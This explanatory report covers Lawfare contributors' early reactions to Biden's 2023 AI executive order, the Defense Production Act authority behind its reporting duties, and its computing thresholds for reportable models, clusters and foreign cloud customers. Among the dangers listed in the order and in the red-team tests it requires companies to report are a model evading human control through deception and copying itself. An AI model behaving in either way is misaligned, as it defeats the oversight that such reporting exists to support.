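# Lawfare's first reactions to Biden's AI executive order, October–November 2023

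## What did the order do, and how did Lawfare's contributors first judge it?

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main act on artificial intelligence (AI). Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, from writing safety guidelines to speeding up visas. It also required reports from the companies that build the most powerful AI models and from the owners of the computing clusters that can train them.

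Lawfare is a US publication on national security law, which the Lawfare Institute publishes in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It runs its own articles and podcasts, and also carries podcasts made by others. In the first month, its contributors discussed the order mostly on podcasts. For several of those episodes, the only text available is short show notes, so the written record of a guest's opinion is often one line by the host.

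An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, based on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give the president. It can make a department write a report, propose a regulation or exercise a power that Congress has granted, but it cannot pass a new statute or spend money that Congress has not provided. A successor can cancel it with a signature. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) pointed out in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* that the last section of Biden's order made everything in it subject to available funds and created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

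Biden issued an executive order largely because Congress could not agree on a law, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, which also warned that understaffed agencies would have to carry out the resulting plans. Biden also wanted to act quickly. According to PBS's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients recalled him telling staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden believed the government had reacted too late to the risks of social media.

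### Many instructions, few duties

The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the full text of the order, is 36 pages long. Section 2 lists eight policy aims. Each aim has its own section, numbered 4 to 11, in which Biden assigned work to named officials, usually with a deadline set in days from the signing.

| Aim | Section | An instruction under it |
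|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 4 | The Commerce Department writes guidelines for developing and testing AI within 270 days |
| Innovation and competition | 5 | The State and Homeland Security departments speed up visas for AI professionals within 90 days |
| Support for workers | 6 | The Council of Economic Advisers reports on AI's effects on the labor market |
| Equity and civil rights | 7 | The Labor Department issues guidance within a year on federal contractors that hire with AI |
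| Protection of consumers, patients, passengers and students | 8 | A Health and Human Services task force plans for AI in health care |
| Privacy | 9 | The White House budget office identifies the personal data that agencies buy from brokers |
| The government's own use of AI | 10 | The budget office issues guidance under which agencies appoint chief AI officers |
| Leadership abroad | 11 | The State Department and the US aid agency publish a handbook on AI in global development within a year |

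Section 12 set up a White House AI Council to coordinate all this. In *President Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the law firm Arnold & Porter counted more than 40 federal agencies that received a directive or a request.

Section 3 defines "agency" to exclude independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Biden could only "encourage" these regulators to act, not direct them to. The order's commands therefore did not cover much of the everyday regulation of private business, including much of finance.

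The order's direct duties on companies take up far less room and are grouped in section 4.2. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order uses this term for a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

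Such a company had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It had to say who owned and held the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs, and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing for flaws and dangerous abilities. Commerce was to issue guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on a few listed dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself.

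The owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Biden based the requirements for both groups on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and question private industry for national defense. The requirements applied only above set computing thresholds.

The order used emergency economic powers to create a separate scheme for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. Another proposal, due within 180 days, would require those resellers to verify their customers' identities, including payment details and internet addresses. These requirements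 could not bind cloud providers until Commerce finished writing the rules.

These are all duties to report or keep records. Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. Elsewhere in the order, Biden used federal funding as leverage. For instance, agencies that fund life-science research had to ensure that laboratories bought synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

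### What appeared on Lawfare's site

Six items that name the order appeared on the site between October 30 and November 30, 2023:

- About October 31, podcast, outside show: *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, episode 479, "Fancy Bear Goes Phishing". Stewart Baker hosted Michael Ellis, Scott Shapiro and Nick Weaver, and Ellis presented the order.
- October 31, podcast, outside show: Schneider, in *Emergency Pod*, an episode of *ChinaTalk*, interviewed Vivek Chilukuri, Bill Drexel and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank.
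- November 2, podcast, Lawfare's own: Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Security*, took up the order alongside Venezuela and the new Speaker of the House. Alan Rozenshtein, Quinta Jurecic and Scott R. Anderson spoke with Eugenia Lostri.
- November 2, article, Lawfare's own: Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, argued for international standards on AI testing and mentioned the order in a single sentence.
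- November 7, podcast, outside show: *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, episode 480, "Putting the SEC in Infosec". Baker hosted Jim Dempsey, Chris Conte and David Kris, and Dempsey presented the order.
- November 28, article, Lawfare's own: Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, judged the order in one paragraph of a piece about something else.

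Two other *ChinaTalk* episodes from about the same time, "Can AI Be Governed?" and one on the AI summit in Britain, cover related subjects, but their titles do not mention the order.

A search found no written article from these weeks devoted to the order. Lawfare's running list of new items for roughly November 2 to 9 has none. Benjamin's (2023) November 10, 17 and 22 editions of *The Week That Was*, the site's weekly summary, contain nothing on the order, and the December 1 edition includes the OpenAI article but no piece about the order itself. These lists could still have missed an article. The weekly summaries, for example, are presented as complete but omit the outside podcasts, where much of the discussion took place.

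None of the six represents Lawfare's judgment as an institution. Lawfare tells *ChinaTalk*'s listeners that it "exercises no editorial control over this podcast", and Baker's show carries a notice that the opinions are the speakers' own.

### One podcast, two readings

Baker is a Washington lawyer, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency and the first head of policy at the Department of Homeland Security. In the notes to episode 479, on Lawfare, Baker put "sweeping" in quotation marks with a mock trademark sign, then summarized Ellis's account and wrote that the order "may or may not actually have real impact on the field". The notes do not separate Ellis's opinion from Baker's, so the remark may not reflect Ellis's view.

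The rest of the notes is just as dry. Baker thought much the same could probably be said of prominent researchers who wanted AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Baker and Shapiro also wondered how dangerous AI could be when the most advanced systems of the day multiplied correctly only 85 percent of the time. Such doubts would give them less reason to expect much from an order meant to contain the danger.

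A week later the tone had changed. In the Cyberlaw Podcast's *Putting the SEC in Infosec* (2023), Dempsey gave what Baker called a "deep dive" into the order. Baker now described it as "surprisingly regulatory", although it still relied on partnership with industry and on "jawboning", or official pressure by persuasion. Baker predicted that the order would almost certainly bring a flood of "detailed regulatory and quasiregulatory initiatives" in the rest of Biden's term.

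Baker partly explained what happened in between by writing that Dempsey was "adding details not available last week when we went live". On October 30 the White House had released a fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which opens with broad claims, such as that the order protects privacy, stands up for workers and promotes innovation. The Federal Register printed the full text on November 1. Baker did not list the new details, but a careful legal reading of section 4 turns up good candidates.

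Under section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" reports from developers and owners of computing clusters, and must "propose regulations" for cloud providers. A later paragraph authorizes the Secretary to issue any rules the cloud scheme needs.

Another provision, in section 4.3, is easier to miss because a reader with only a summary could take it for one more set of guidelines. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to work the AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that sets technical standards, is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Within a further 240 days, White House officials were to coordinate agencies in taking steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions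 thereof", by regulation or other means. The voluntary framework could thus become a source of binding rules.

The full text explains the shift well, though probably not completely. The speaker had also changed, and Dempsey may have been more inclined than Ellis to take the order seriously. Baker's two comments don't contradict each other, because an order can lead to a lot of rulemaking and still have little effect on how companies build AI.

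### A cage, or mostly studies?

An episode of *Rational Security* came between those two. In its notes, Rozenshtein and colleagues called the order "groundbreaking" and saw it as the first steps toward a real regulatory regime. They also asked, without answering in the notes, whether it was a responsible step or threatened to put American AI development "in a regulatory cage".

Two of the four speakers wrote about the order again before the end of November, after OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17 and then rehired him under pressure from employees and from Microsoft, its main investor. Lostri and colleagues, writing with the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, concluded that society cannot leave AI companies to regulate themselves. They found the order thin by that standard, writing that it "mostly seeks to kick off more studies and guidance", with some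 requirements for federal contractors, and that several of its toughest provisions applied only to models nobody had built yet. They thought this was "not a bad place to be", but said it was uncertain when or how binding obligations would follow.

They also argued that Washington had for decades offered voluntary frameworks to companies that sold insecure software, and that this approach had failed because companies did not profit from slowing down to design securely. They expected AI companies to face the same incentives.

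This is less restrictive than a cage, and at first it also seems to contradict "surprisingly regulatory". Much of the difference arises because the writers were counting different things. Baker was forecasting how much official activity the order would produce, and his word "quasiregulatory" let him include guidance. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma were asking what a company had to do in November 2023, which was very little. Their description better matched the text of the order as it stood, but Baker and Dempsey had noticed how many of its instructions pointed toward future rules.

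Similar doubts appeared outside Lawfare. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), published in *Time* on November 1, reported that experts saw unanswered questions about how the order would work in practice.

### Two later items: industry and the explainer

Gluck, Wright and Patja (2023), a *Lawfare Podcast* episode from December 6, after the first month was over, covered what the order meant for technology companies. Lawfare's Matt Gluck interviewed Bill Wright, head of government affairs at the search company Elastic. Gluck asked whether companies that compete in AI could collaborate, which parts of the order might help smaller firms keep up, and whether companies could dictate their own processes for complying with its broad objectives. The show notes include the questions but not Wright's answers.

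The order's text partly answers them. Companies had real latitude over compliance at first, because they would report red-team tests they designed themselves until NIST issued its guidance. For smaller firms, section 5 offered a pilot program to share AI research resources and up to $2 million from an existing small-business competition. The money was tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model, so the computing resources were likely to matter more.

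The first long written treatment found on Lawfare is dated January 3, 2024. Dougall and Ostrowski, both graduate students at the time, went through all thirteen sections in order and recorded who had to do what by when. Their article is especially useful for the long middle sections that the podcast notes hardly mention. They did not judge whether the order was strong or weak. They left out the numerical thresholds that determined which models and clusters companies had to report, and they mentioned the DPA without asking whether that law could support the duties. They also overstated the order's force by writing that section 5.3 "instructs" the Federal Trade Commission to use its rulemaking power. The commission is an independent regulator, and under section 3 the order could not command such bodies.

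### Did the flood come?

The forecast in Baker's notes covered the rest of Biden's term, so it can be checked. In November 2024, Brookings (2024), Lawfare's partner institution, asked several of its scholars to look back on the order's first year. The administration said agencies had completed each of 150 requirements. This is the government's assessment of its own work, but the scholars' examples confirm that agencies produced a great deal.

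The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and operate, issued final guidance on agencies' use of AI in March 2024. It identified uses that affect people's safety or rights, such as screening job applicants or identifying criminal suspects, and required agencies to test those systems in realistic conditions. For uses that affect rights, agencies also had to look for and reduce disparities between demographic groups. OMB issued a companion memorandum on buying AI in October. Later that month, the White House released a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework that barred some uses, including tracking people for exercising protected rights. The Treasury wrote its report on AI and cybersecurity, then went beyond the order's requirements by seeking public comment on AI in finance.

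The Brookings list includes the first version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but that framework predates the order, which cited it as an existing document in October 2023.

Baker was right about the volume of measures that followed, most of which were "quasiregulatory". The main products that Brookings described were guidance, memoranda, reports and voluntary testing agreements with AI companies. The strongest of them bound federal agencies, and none was a final rule binding the developers of advanced models. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma came closer than Baker to describing the kind of measure, with the phrase "studies and guidance".

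Dempsey's most specific prediction held up well. In episode 480 he said that the OMB guidance, then still a draft, would drive federal AI contracting in significant ways, though the other speakers had tried to make fun of it for being even more detailed than the order. A year later Cameron Kerry of Brookings judged the guidance perhaps the most consequential product of the whole order, and expected it to shape the market because the government is such a large customer. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler was more cautious, because agencies could seek waivers or read the definitions narrowly, and they had a poor record of disclosure. Under an earlier reporting requirement, the Justice Department had listed four uses of AI in 2023, none of them facial recognition, although government auditors had found that the department used facial recognition extensively. Agencies had until December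 1, 2024 to comply with the new guidance, so at the time of the review nobody could tell how far it would change their behavior.

Other contributors thought the order's main weakness was the lack of binding law. Nicol Turner Lee wrote that the order lacked the enforcement needed to protect civil rights consistently and that Congress would have to provide it. Courtney Radsch thought the order had done little about the market power of the largest technology companies.

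The order's deadlines also made the rules that Baker had foreseen less likely. If Homeland Security took the full 180 days for its infrastructure guidelines, the 240 days allowed for steps to make them mandatory would end in late December 2024. Trump, who had already said he would revoke the order, took office four weeks later.

Before the handover, Brookings had suggested that some of the order's work might continue after a repeal because agencies were carrying it out. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, so the agencies no longer had Biden's instruction to finish the rules they had started. Four days later, on a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2025) discussed the revocation as part of a shift in federal policy toward "relentless innovation".

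## Could the Defense Production Act support the reporting duties?

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, as his legal authority for the reporting duties. Lawyers and critics soon asked whether the law authorized them. The issue returned in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the law much more harshly against an AI company.

### What the Act allows

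The original Act had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four expire in 1953, including those that let the government requisition property and set wages and prices. Titles I, III and VII remain, and the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, explains them in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Under Title I, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also control how materials and services are distributed. Trump used Title I during the COVID-19 pandemic to direct General Motors, General Electric and other companies to make ventilators (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*).

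Title III lets the government support companies that expand production of something defense needs, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In 2026, for example, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

Title VII contains definitions and smaller powers, and the relevant part is section 705. Under that section (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code), the president may require reports and records from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may decide what information is needed, but it must serve to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes gathering information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense.

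Before using this power, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. It must keep a company's answers confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, in the Federal Register, cites the DPA as a whole without naming a title, but it required only disclosure. Developers had to report on their training, model weights and red-teaming "on an ongoing basis", and cluster owners had to report on their machines. Section 4.2 did not make anyone build a model, sell one to the military or serve the government before other customers, as an order under Title I could. It also offered no money, so Title III was not relevant.

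Biden said these reports were meant to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The Act has traditionally dealt with availability, but the emphasis on verifying safety gave critics a reason to object.

### The objection in 2023

The early legal analysis came from outside Lawfare. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, told clients to expect attention in the coming months to whether the president had the authority to compel these disclosures. The firm set out the relevant definitions and left the question open. (It also listed fixing wages and setting price ceilings among the Act's powers, though Congress had dropped those 70 years earlier.)

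Much depends on the Act's definition of "national defense", which covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity", as well as emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The 1950 definition was far narrower and, according to Mehra, covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Critical infrastructure can be "physical or cyber-based", so the Act does not automatically exclude software.

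Critics objected more to Biden's use of the law than to the definition. The New Atlantis' *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on November 20, described the DPA as a law for helping industry supply necessary resources in a security crisis. It argued that using the DPA to regulate an emerging technology "surely strains the law's intent" and let the executive branch get around Congress.

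No written Lawfare analysis of this question has turned up from the first weeks after the order. The remarks in the podcast notes are about how much the order would regulate, not whether the DPA permitted it, though guests may have argued about the DPA on air.

### Commerce's answer

The Commerce Department acted before the argument was settled. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys defense-related industries, sent AI developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline. In September, the bureau proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent.

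The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would require companies above the computing thresholds to notify the bureau every quarter of relevant activities, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would send them questions about training, security and red-teaming, which they would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds.

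The proposal also contains the government's fullest legal argument. Commerce relied on section 705, and in particular on the sentence about industry studies. It made four claims:

- Makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know who is building advanced models and whether it should stimulate their development.
- A model that behaves unpredictably could cause accidents in military equipment, so the government needs to know how companies test for reliability.
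- Attackers could disable or manipulate a model, so the government needs to know how companies protect it.
- Foreign adversaries or terrorists could use these models to develop weapons, so the government needs to know what dangerous abilities companies have found.

The first three fit the statute well. A defense department that plans to depend on a product has an obvious interest in how many firms make it and whether it works. The fourth fits less well because it concerns the harm a product could do in the wrong hands more than industry's capacity to supply the military. Commerce tried to connect it to the statute by saying that the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter those dangers.

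### Testing the two sides

The Defense Production Act's text favors Commerce on the basic question of whether the department could require the reports. Section 705 expressly allows the government to require reports by regulation, and the 2003 amendment lets it ask for them to study an industry. On that reading, Commerce could require reports even if it was not placing an order or paying a subsidy at the time.

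Mehra, then a law student at Yale and a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made the most detailed case against Biden. She accepted that section 705 was the plausible source of authority but stressed that it serves the "enforcement or administration" of the Act, whose main purpose is to secure critical goods. Presidents had used the Act for things like minerals, masks and vaccines, and she pointed out that AI was not in short supply.

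This history weakens the case for using the Act less than it seems to. Most of these examples involve getting something produced or delivered, which Titles I and III cover. They are weak evidence of when the government may conduct a survey, and a survey that had to wait for a shortage would give little warning. Mehra's own account also includes Reagan's use of the Act for research on fiber optics and microelectronics for weapons systems, so the Act had been applied to new technology before.

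She also objected that the order's aims, such as preventing discrimination and labeling AI-generated content, had no clear connection to defense. But the passages she quoted come from the opening sections, which apply to the whole order. The paragraph that created the reporting duties refers to "the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure".

Mehra's stronger argument was that the disclosures seemed "more oriented toward informing future regulatory frameworks" than toward supplying the military. Commerce's description of its usual surveys supports her, since most cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. Newsroom America lists a typical one from November 2026, a plan to survey roughly 500 manufacturing entities on what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. Quarterly reports on whether a model could help someone make a biological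 weapon are a different kind of inquiry. The Bureau of Industry and Security also promoted its proposal as vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds closer to safety regulation than to an industry survey.

Critics could also appeal to the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. Mehra suggested that compliance costs might be large enough to trigger the doctrine, though she had no dollar figures. Commerce estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be small for firms that spend billions of dollars on computing. Critics would have a better argument in the political significance of regulating AI, although a duty to report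 is a mild form of regulation.

Earlier uses of the Act make Biden's reliance on it for the reporting duties look less unusual, but they do not make it lawful. Trump used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden used it to speed up the production of baby formula. Mehra considered both uses unlawful stretches. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool of economic intervention.

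The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and she cited the DPA as one possible basis. If she is right, the DPA can be used to make AI developers disclose information, and the remaining dispute is over how closely each question must relate to defense. A survey of who was building advanced models, and how securely, would probably have been related closely enough, but an open-ended duty to report every relevant safety result would have been easier to challenge.

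No court appears to have ruled on the question before the order ended. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, listed the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from November 15, 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could try to use it for reporting duties again.

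### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth gave it until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

The next day, Lawfare published a legal analysis titled *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Alan Rozenshtein, who wrote it, is a law professor at the University of Minnesota and Lawfare's research director, and he spoke on the November 2023 *Rational Security* episode. His Lawfare biography says he consults on technology policy and lists no connection with Anthropic.

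Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, a move he called "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting requirements under Title VII. He wrote that Biden's precedent "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. The precedent made it harder for the company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. But even if the Act covers AI, a particular demand may still be unlawful, and a demand to supply a product raises questions that a reporting requirement does not.

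The main question is whether the government can make a company supply something it does not already sell. Rozenshtein drew on James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who noted that some agencies think it can but that the statute does not clearly authorize this. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject orders for items it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

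The answer may therefore depend on what counts as the same product. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions on use, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could reply that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad language on allocating services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary arguably favored the government. A Claude retrained without its safeguards would look much more like a new product, and forcing Anthropic to make it might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

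Rozenshtein also noted the irony that Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirements "overreach", while a Republican administration was now threatening something far more coercive. The 2023 precedent should not carry too much weight, though, because Biden used a different title of the Act and his order had been revoked. It shows how one administration read the law, but it is weak evidence of how far Title I extends.

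### Is the Act still in force?

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, relied on voluntary cooperation, which does not require a power to compel, so it did not depend on resolving the dispute over section 705.

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. When Biden signed his order, the Act was in force until September 30, 2025, under a renewal described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. It then lapsed until November, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, and then extended it to September 30, 2026.

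Congress appears to have extended the Defense Production Act once more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August draft of a stopgap spending bill, moved the Act's expiry to December 11, 2026. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the bill passed both chambers by wide margins and became law in early September. The Department of Energy announced its refinery funding on October 8, which is consistent with the extension having stayed in the final text. On that basis, the Act was still in force on December 5, 2026.

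A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out. The bill had no Senate companion as of mid-August.

The president's power to demand information might outlast the rest of the Act. Under section 705, the president can use it while the law is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the permanent provisions, so a company that received a demand after the Act lapsed would have grounds to contest it.

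## Who had to report under the computing thresholds?

When Biden signed the order, probably no existing AI model was large enough for its developer to have to report it. The administration chose the computing thresholds with the next generation of models in mind.

### The interim thresholds

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters companies had to report, and to keep that definition up to date. Until Commerce did so, three thresholds applied, according to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023):

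| What a company had to report | Interim threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training | None |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | None |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | Machines in a single data center, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second |

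An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. The model thresholds are based on the total number of operations used in training, while the cluster threshold is based on computing speed. A company could therefore own a reportable cluster without ever training a reportable model.

The thresholds substituted for the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which depends mainly on what a model can do. A company cannot test a model's abilities before building it, but it knows roughly how much computation it plans to buy.

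The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model did not fully match its computing thresholds. The definition required "at least tens of billions of parameters" (roughly, the model's weights) and training on broad data. A specialized biology model could pass 10^23 operations without meeting either condition. The order did not explain how to treat such a model, but it required reports on "any model" above the thresholds, which suggests that passing the threshold would have been enough to require a report.

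### A worked example

A cluster exactly at the threshold has a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. If a company used the whole cluster for one training run at full capacity, the run would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below full capacity, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. At 40 percent utilization, the run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a biology model would reach its lower threshold in about 42 minutes.

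In Schneider's *AI Executive Order*, the written version of the *ChinaTalk* emergency episode that Lawfare carried, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the threshold at around 20,000 of Nvidia's H100s, then the company's latest AI chip. The count depends on precision, meaning how many digits the chip keeps for each number. Fist's figure roughly fits the H100's top speed, which it reaches with 8-bit numbers. With the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training, an H100 performs only about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed and 40 percent utilization, 20,000 of them would need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations.

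Fist thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had probably taken about a fifth of 10^26 operations to train. Henshall reported the same estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Both were outside estimates, because OpenAI had not published the figure.

Two weeks after the signing, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reported the general view that no current system had reached the threshold. Officials had intended this. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who attended a White House briefing, told Henshall that an official expected the threshold to exclude current models but probably cover the next generation.

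The duties also covered companies that intended to build such a model, so a leading developer might have had to report its plans before it finished the model. Even so, *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, predicted little short-term effect, because the companies most likely to cross the threshold soon, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, had already promised the White House in July to test their models before releasing them.

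### The "hoops" for GPT-5

Schneider wrote in his notes on Lawfare that the episode would discuss the "hoops" a company would have to jump through to train GPT-5, and whether they were enough. Fist and two CNAS colleagues, Vivek Chilukuri and Bill Drexel, also spent a good part of the episode on immigration and federal hiring, which Drexel found the most exciting part of the order, "if it works".

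Jordan Schneider, the host, joked that the government "now politely requests" a developer's test results and security plans, and asked whether that mattered at all. Fist replied with a hypothetical case in which a red team finds that a model would let someone carry out a new kind of large biological attack. As far as Fist could tell, the order gave the government no power to stop the company from releasing the model, or even from publishing its weights for anyone to use.

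Schneider also worried that a company might run worthless tests or have poor security. "There's no enforcement mechanism here," he said. He was only partly right. Reporting was mandatory and a company that willfully refused risked a penalty, but until NIST wrote its guidance, a company could comply by reporting bad tests.

Fist still thought the reports were useful because they would give officials the data they needed for any further steps. Chilukuri saw some value in learning whose red teams were doing the work and whose were "just phoning it in". Fist also said regulators could demand so much reporting that the cost of compliance would block a release, although nothing in the order suggests that Biden intended this.

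Experts outside the episode disagreed about what would happen after an alarming report. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Henshall that the government would intervene and might order the company to delete the model. Helen Toner of CSET called the outcome "totally unclear". Fist's reading is closest to the text, which requires disclosure but doesn't provide for any action afterward.

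A general AI model might help someone make a known biological weapon, but Drexel thought that current ones offered only what a person could already find on the internet, faster but with mistakes. Specialized biological design tools worried him more in the long run, because they might eventually design more precise pathogens and get around the screening of DNA orders. Some of these tools could be fairly small and still do harm, he said.

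That is a good reason for a threshold 1,000 times lower, though a small enough tool would fall below even that one. Fist was more interested in the order's measures on suppliers of synthetic DNA. Screening at that stage can work even if the customer used software too small to report.

The group had fewer answers on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Schneider doubted that anyone could produce a good framework for them within 270 days, because the technology was changing so quickly. Understanding AI explained that requiring everyone who modified an open model to test it again would heavily burden small companies and flood the government with paperwork. It added that without that requirement, a malicious developer could avoid reporting by starting from someone else's model. No open model was yet large enough to require a decision.

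### Foreign customers of American clouds

The order had a separate scheme for cloud providers, aimed at foreign developers who train models on clusters rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The scheme rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, which lets a president control transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Biden used an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

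The interim test for cloud customers was narrower than the one for American developers. A training run counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster at the 10^20 threshold. The test had no lower figure for biology, presumably because the emergency concerned cyberattacks.

Chilukuri expected the government to use the reports to learn about the market and to prepare for more explicit restrictions on cloud computing. Export controls already kept Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them.

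*Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Fist 2024), published in *ChinaTalk*, describes a rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024. Cloud providers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and report a covered training run within 15 days. Commerce could also order them to cut off a particular customer, or all customers in a country, if it found a pattern of malicious cyber activity. This went further than anything the order required of American developers.

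Fist noted that the proposal left out the order's computing thresholds. The proposal described the models by their dangerous abilities, and its only number was the "tens of billions of parameters" from the order's definition. A cloud provider would need something it could measure in advance. Billing records would help, since a customer using 20,000 linked H100s is probably doing a large training run. But a customer who could afford such a run could also pay for shell companies and false identities.

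On April 29, 2024, the last day for public comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule, Lawfare published *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). The article compared the proposal to the checks that banks make on their customers. Allison and Triolo are both technology policy consultants, and Triolo advises technology clients. They thought Commerce was trying to solve three problems with one rule: hackers who rent American servers, Chinese companies that get around the chip controls, and the wider dangers of advanced AI.

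They doubted that cloud providers could easily supply all the information. A provider can see how much capacity a customer uses, but it would have to take the customer's word on safety tests and past security breaches. They also expected trouble with allies. A group of French experts had already warned President Emmanuel Macron that the scheme could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere.

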